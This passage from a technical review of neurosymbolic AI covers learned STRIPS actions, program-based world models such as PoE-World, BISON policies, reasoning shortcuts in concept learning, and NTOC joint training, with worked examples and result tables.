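In most of the symbolic designs so far, people supplied the rules. De Smet and colleagues wrote the movement and damage rules of the grid game, and the programs that helped SymT and the next-state models in Blocksworld had the complete STRIPS actions. These results don't show whether a system that has to learn its rules would work on larger problems. A system may also have to learn its symbols, for example with a network trained to recognise pedestrians in images, and it can learn them wrongly without this showing in its answers.

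### Extracting STRIPS actions from a transformer

Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of actions and then extracted preconditions and effects that an ordinary planner could use. In training, a program picked legal and illegal actions with equal probability and labelled them as such. The transformer learned to predict these labels without seeing the states between actions.

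Their first design, the STRIPS Transformer, has one attention head for each fact. For each fact and action, it learns three numbers, which record whether the action requires the fact, whether it changes the fact, and whether it deletes it. To check an action, the head for each required fact finds the most recent action that changed that fact. If that earlier action deleted the fact, the new action is illegal.

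Finding the last relevant action is the FlipFlop problem, which defeats attention that averages over many positions. The STRIPS Transformer uses "stick-breaking" attention instead, which gives an earlier action j the weight

$$w(i,j) = S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1-S(i,k)\bigr),$$

where S(i, j) is a score from 0 to 1 for how relevant action j is to action i. Take the sequence pick-up(a), put-down(a), pick-up(b), and the head for "handempty". Suppose the scores are 0.8 for pick-up(a) and 0.9 for put-down(a). The later action, put-down(a), has a weight of 0.9, while pick-up(a) has only 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08. Put-down(a) leaves the hand empty, so the network predicts that pick-up(b) is legal.

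The second design, the SB Transformer, is a standard transformer with stick-breaking attention and no position encodings. None of its parameters stands for a precondition or an effect, so Núñez-Molina and colleagues added artificial actions to the sequences. One kind makes a given fact true at the start. Another kind, test-p, changes nothing and is legal only if the fact p is true. After training, a program can reconstruct the state at any point in a sequence from the network's predictions about the test actions, then compare the states before and after each action. A fact counts as a precondition if it was true before at least 95% of the action's occurrences, and as an effect if adding or deleting it was the most frequent outcome.

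A classical planner then used the extracted actions to solve problems with new initial states and goals. The table gives percentage scores, averaged over three runs, for the larger version of each domain. A sequence counts as correct only if the network labels every action in it correctly. Training sequences had up to 50 actions and test sequences up to 200, except in Maze, where the limits were 200 and 400.

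| Domain | STRIPS Transformer: training | Test | Planning | SB Transformer: training | Test | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 54.4 | 28.6 | 53 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Ferry, 8 cars | 74.2 | 53.8 | 28 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Sliding puzzle, 8 tiles | 98.6 | 65.0 | 63 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Maze, 7 by 7 | 15.8 | 2.1 | 0 | 100 | 95.8 | 98 |
| Logistics, 5 cities | 95.9 | 90.2 | 88 | 100 | 98.7 | 100 |

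The STRIPS Transformer did worse in every domain, although its structure matches the problem exactly. Núñez-Molina and colleagues think it is harder to train. Its best Blocksworld run got 97.9% of the training sequences right and led to 94% success in planning, so the design can work when training succeeds.

Transformers with ordinary attention and position encodings got over 99% of the training sequences right but only 24% to 58% of the longer test sequences. Yet a planner using STRIPS actions extracted from these same networks solved at least 98% of the planning problems when the extraction used short sequences, and at most 32% when it used long ones. The networks had learned what each action does but did not track the state accurately in long sequences. The planner applies each extracted action exactly, so it can produce long plans without this problem.

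This is good evidence that learned rules can extend to longer plans, but not that they can extend to more objects. Training and planning used the same eight blocks, and each action, such as stacking A on B, was a separate item in a vocabulary of 128. Núñez-Molina and colleagues show that replacing A and B with variables in the SB Transformer's rules gives the usual general "stack" action, but they don't report using it to plan with nine blocks.

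The designers also supplied the facts' names, through the test actions, and each fact's value at the start and end of a sequence. The STRIPS Transformer had less of this information, because its test actions covered only the facts in the goal. In one Blocksworld run, it learned an unnamed fact that stack(A, B) requires and deletes. The fact is apparently holding(A), which never occurs in an initial state or a goal.

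### World models made of small programs

Another way to get explicit rules is to have a language model write them. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tests this on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. The language model reads short extracts from a demonstration lasting less than a minute and writes hundreds of small Python programs. One program might encode the rule that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform sets the player's horizontal velocity to −2.

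The system turns each program's prediction into a probability distribution by adding some noise. It then multiplies the distributions, each raised to the power of a learned weight:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}.$$

Suppose the velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. A correct program gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a faulty one gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both programs have a weight of 1, the combined model gives −2 and 0 a probability of 47% each. If training lowers the faulty program's weight to 0.2, the probability of −2 rises to 76%. The system deletes programs with very low weights. A program whose condition doesn't hold, such as the skull rule when no skull is near, gives every outcome the same probability and so has no effect.

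Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the models on altered games with more objects. Pong-Alt has three balls and three opponents, and the altered Montezuma's Revenge has a new map with more enemies and ladders. The models started from demonstrations of the original games, though the agents could practise for up to 3,000 steps before the evaluation. The agent lost by an average of 12.3 points in Pong and 13.7 in Pong-Alt. It reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts at the original Montezuma's Revenge and in 4 of 9 at the altered one. Performance therefore fell only slightly, although the agent was not very good at either original game. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, overtook it in Pong after more than a million steps but never reached the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

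WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes a single program for the whole game, also had the demonstrations. It never reached the key, and its model of Montezuma's Revenge let the player fly around the map. Both systems use symbolic code, so the comparison suggests that dividing knowledge into small, separately weighted pieces matters more than using symbols. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that neural networks can be divided this way too.

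PoE-World works from a list of objects with their types, positions and velocities rather than from raw images. An object detector supplies the list, and the team had to modify the detector by hand for each game. The language model is another source of knowledge. Montezuma's Revenge is a famous game, so the model may have drawn on descriptions of its rules in the training text as well as on the demonstration.

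### Policies with 10,000 objects

*Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BISON, a system for simulated robots. Its designers supply the possible facts, the preconditions and effects of each high-level action, and a function that turns observations into facts. From demonstrations, BISON learns rules for when to use each action, and a small neural network learns the movements that carry it out.

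The rules come from working backwards from the goal. If an action a deletes nothing in the goal g, the facts needed before it are

$$\mathrm{regr}(g,a) = (g \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

Here is how this would work for a Blocksworld demonstration that picks up block a and stacks it on block b:

1. The goal is on(a, b), and the last action, stack(a, b), adds it. Before that action, holding(a) and clear(b) must be true. This gives the rule "if the goal is on(a, b), a is in the hand and b is clear, stack a on b".
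2. The action before that, pick-up(a), adds holding(a). It needs a to be clear and on the table and the hand to be empty, and b must already be clear. These conditions form a second rule, which leads to pick-up(a).
3. The program replaces a and b with the variables x and y, so both rules apply to any two blocks.

When several rules apply, the one closest to the goal has priority. The policy doesn't search, so it can run quickly on very large problems. Chen and colleagues report that it solves problems with 10,000 relevant objects in under a minute, while LAMA struggles with a few hundred.

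This figure does not include robot execution. When the neural network also had to carry out the movements, BISON was trained on 200 demonstrations with three objects and tested on one to ten objects. Its average success rate over eight environments was 79%, ranging from 54% to 99%. Most failures happened when the network had to carry out an action in an unfamiliar position. In the basic Blocks environment, BISON succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 33% for a network that received the same symbolic facts but no high-level actions. BISON's advantage in Blocks therefore came from more than the symbolic facts, but it includes the benefit of action descriptions that BISON did not have to learn.

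Chen and colleagues also prove that some finite set of demonstrations is enough for any number of objects if the parts of the goal can be achieved independently in any order. Building towers breaks this condition. If the goals are on(a, b) and on(b, c), an agent that puts a on b first has to take a off again before it can move b. The theorem therefore doesn't cover tall towers in ordinary Blocksworld.

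The three approaches differ in what they leave to learning:

| System | What people supply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| STRIPS and SB Transformers | action names, fact names, labels for legal actions | preconditions and effects |
| PoE-World | object types, positions and velocities; a pretrained language model | how objects move and interact |
| BISON | fact names, preconditions and effects, a function from observations to facts | when to use each action, and robot control |

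### Right answers from wrong symbols

All three depend on symbols that mean what their designers intended. A neural network that learns the symbols from images, with feedback only on the final answer, can get every answer right with the wrong symbols. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

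In their example, a car's neural network looks at the road and reports whether there is a red light and whether there is a pedestrian. A logical rule makes the car stop if either is present. The training data contain only images and the correct decisions, "stop" or "go". Suppose the network learns to report every pedestrian as a red light. The car still makes the right decision each time, so the training loss can't reveal the mistake. An ambulance then reuses the network with a new rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency:

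| Road | Network's report | Car | Ambulance should | Ambulance does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, green light | nothing | goes | go | go |
| clear, red light | red light | stops | go | go |
| pedestrian, green light | red light | stops | stop | go |
| pedestrian, red light | red light | stops | stop | go |

The ambulance's rule is correct, but its network gives the rule the wrong facts. A program that checked the decisions against the rule would find no error, because it would use the same facts. More training images of the same kind would not help either, since the shortcut already fits all of them.

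Marconato and colleagues give a formula for the number of ways a network can fit the training data, under idealised conditions:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\,\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\ \text{for every situation } g \text{ in training}\Bigr\}.$$

Here g is the real situation, α(g) is the network's output for that situation, and β is the rule that turns an output into a decision. The sum counts every α that always leads to the right decision. In the driving example, the network must identify the clear road with a green light correctly, because no other output leads to "go". It can map each of the other three situations to any of the three outputs that lead to "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

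According to the formula, shortcuts also depend on the rule itself, the situations that occur in training, the training objective and the design of the network. The rule matters because several different reports lead to the same decision. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and gives the example of an addition problem where swapping two digits still satisfies every constraint.

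Suppose one network sees only the traffic light and another sees only the road. The first can no longer confuse pedestrians with lights, and the correct solution is the only one that fits all four situations. But if pedestrians appear in training only when the light is red, a network that never recognises a pedestrian also fits the training data. The car would then fail to stop for a pedestrian at a green light, which is an out-of-distribution failure even if every object in the scene is familiar.

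Each remedy removes some of the 27 possibilities, at a cost. The counts below apply the formula to the original example, in which one network sees the whole scene:

| Remedy | What it requires | Possibilities left |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 27 |
| label pedestrians at green lights | someone to label the contents of those images | 9 |
| reconstruct the situation from the report | a second network and more training | 6 |
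| also train on the ambulance's decisions | a second task with its own rule and data | 4 |
| separate networks for light and road | knowing in advance where to look for each | 1 |

Reconstruction forces the network to give different reports for different situations, so it cannot report both pedestrians and red lights as red lights. But the network could still swap the two names, and the ambulance would then stop at red lights and drive on when a pedestrian was in the way. Combining reconstruction with the ambulance task would still leave one shortcut.

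In experiments with four data sets, Marconato and colleagues found that shortcuts arise even with large, unbiased training sets, and that no remedy works in every case. They prove that the problem affects several kinds of neurosymbolic model, because it comes mainly from the supplied knowledge rather than from a particular way of reasoning with it. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses the limits of reconstruction and concept labels. Pretrained vision-language models can provide labels without manual work, but according to Marra and colleagues, a model trained on those labels may inherit their mistakes.

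The grid game may have the same weakness. The NeSy-MM learns enemy movement only from a record of hits, so different movement patterns may explain the same hits on a small grid but lead to different predictions on a larger one. De Smet and colleagues didn't report comparing the learned movements with the true ones. Núñez-Molina and colleagues avoid much of this ambiguity by labelling facts at the end of each sequence.

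### Learning both at once

Marra and colleagues cite two encouraging results on how learned structure performs outside the training range. Neural Logic Machines, a 2019 design, generalised from small to larger problems in tasks such as sorting and reasoning about graphs. The second result comes from NTOC, a system that learns logical rules together with the network that reads the symbols (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training*).

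NTOC starts with a set of rules that allows every combination of symbols and answers. A search program then repeatedly splits this set into more specific cases and removes cases that the data hardly support. Between searches, the network trains to output symbols that fit the remaining rules.

The search gives each rule a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. If a rule needs two symbols to be true and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the rule holds with probability 0.72 and its loss is about 0.33. A rule that allows everything always has a loss of 0, so the search also favours rules that allow fewer combinations.

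Learning both parts at once makes shortcuts easy to find. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of digits, where the model is given only the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule. Liu and colleagues reduce the risk by first training the network on 100 images of digits. During joint training, they also reward it for making the correct sum more likely than other sums.

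They trained on additions of three-digit numbers, written as images, and tested on longer ones. They compared NTOC with an LSTM, a DNC (a neural network with an external memory) and DeepProbLog, which had the true rules of addition. All the models processed the numbers one position at a time, starting with the last digit. The first three columns give the percentage of completely correct answers on new images. The last two give the error rate per image that would explain these scores if every misread digit spoiled the answer and nothing else went wrong:

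| Model | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Error per image, 5 digits | Error per image, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTOC | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DNC | 87.6 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| LSTM | 81.6 | 61.1 | 35.1 | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| DeepProbLog, with the rules | 89.7 | 80.9 | timed out | 1.1% | – |

NTOC's accuracy falls from 91.2% on 5-digit additions to 68.6% on 20-digit ones, but its implied error rate per image stays the same. The learned rules apparently work equally well at both lengths, but longer additions contain more images to misread. Liu and colleagues also conclude that most of NTOC's errors come from misreading digits. When they tested it with images from the training set, it got 91.9% of the 20-digit additions right.

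The DNC's error rate hardly grows with length either, so it extrapolates almost as steadily without explicit rules. This is probably due in large part to every model processing one position at a time, and so repeating the same small task. NTOC's advantage over the DNC is mostly a lower error rate at every length.

In the Tower of Hanoi task, the models saw images of the puzzle and had to predict the best moves. The designers first trained NTOC's network to compare the sizes of two disks, using 500 examples. The scores are percentages of sequences with every move right:

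| Test | LSTM | DNC | NTOC | DeepProbLog, with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 disks instead of 5 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| sequences of 5 moves instead of 3 | 91.1 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 96.7 |
| both changes | 73.6 | 65.4 | 84.3 | 88.4 |

Learned rules clearly helped when the number of disks grew, but when only the sequences were longer, NTOC and the DNC scored about the same. DeepProbLog, which used the true rules, scored 2 to 4 points higher than NTOC, so NTOC had recovered most of the benefit of those rules.

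### Rules that no longer hold

This test uses only odd numbers of disks. In the usual puzzle, the shortest solution starts by moving the smallest disk to the target pillar if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare pillar if it is even. A model that learned "start with the target pillar" from five-disk puzzles would be right for seven and nine disks but wrong for six and eight. Liu and colleagues' test can't distinguish this rule from one that depends on the number of disks.

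Rules that people supply can also be wrong in a new setting, and Marra and colleagues warn that wrong or overly strict constraints can make a model worse. If the floor of the grid game were icy, so that every step carried the agent two squares, the NeSy-MM's movement rule would put the agent one square off after one move to the right and five squares off after five.

In half of BISON's test environments, objects sometimes jump to a random place, which the action descriptions don't mention. In the Factory environment with these jumps, two planners never succeeded when they planned only once, but succeeded in 59% and 51% of attempts when they could replan after getting stuck. BISON, which chooses each action from the current facts, succeeded in 62% of attempts with jumps and 97% without them. Some actions in Factory also have uncertain results, so the jumps aren't the only reason to replan.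 In the Blocks environment, the jumps lowered BISON's success only from 99% to 95%. Checking the state after every action can therefore make up for some missing knowledge, as long as the facts about that state are correct.

How strictly a model enforces its rules also matters. PoE-World adds noise to each program's prediction, so an outcome that contradicts one program keeps some probability, and new data can lower that program's weight. But it also learns hard constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes. Removing these constraints reduced successful attempts from 5 to 2 out of 9 in Montezuma's Revenge and from 4 to 2 in the altered version, while next-step prediction accuracy barely changed. The constraints seem to have helped with planning in both versions, although nine attempts are too few to be sure. If one of these constraints were false in some game, the model would assign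 zero probability to the true next scene, and changing the programs' weights could not correct this.
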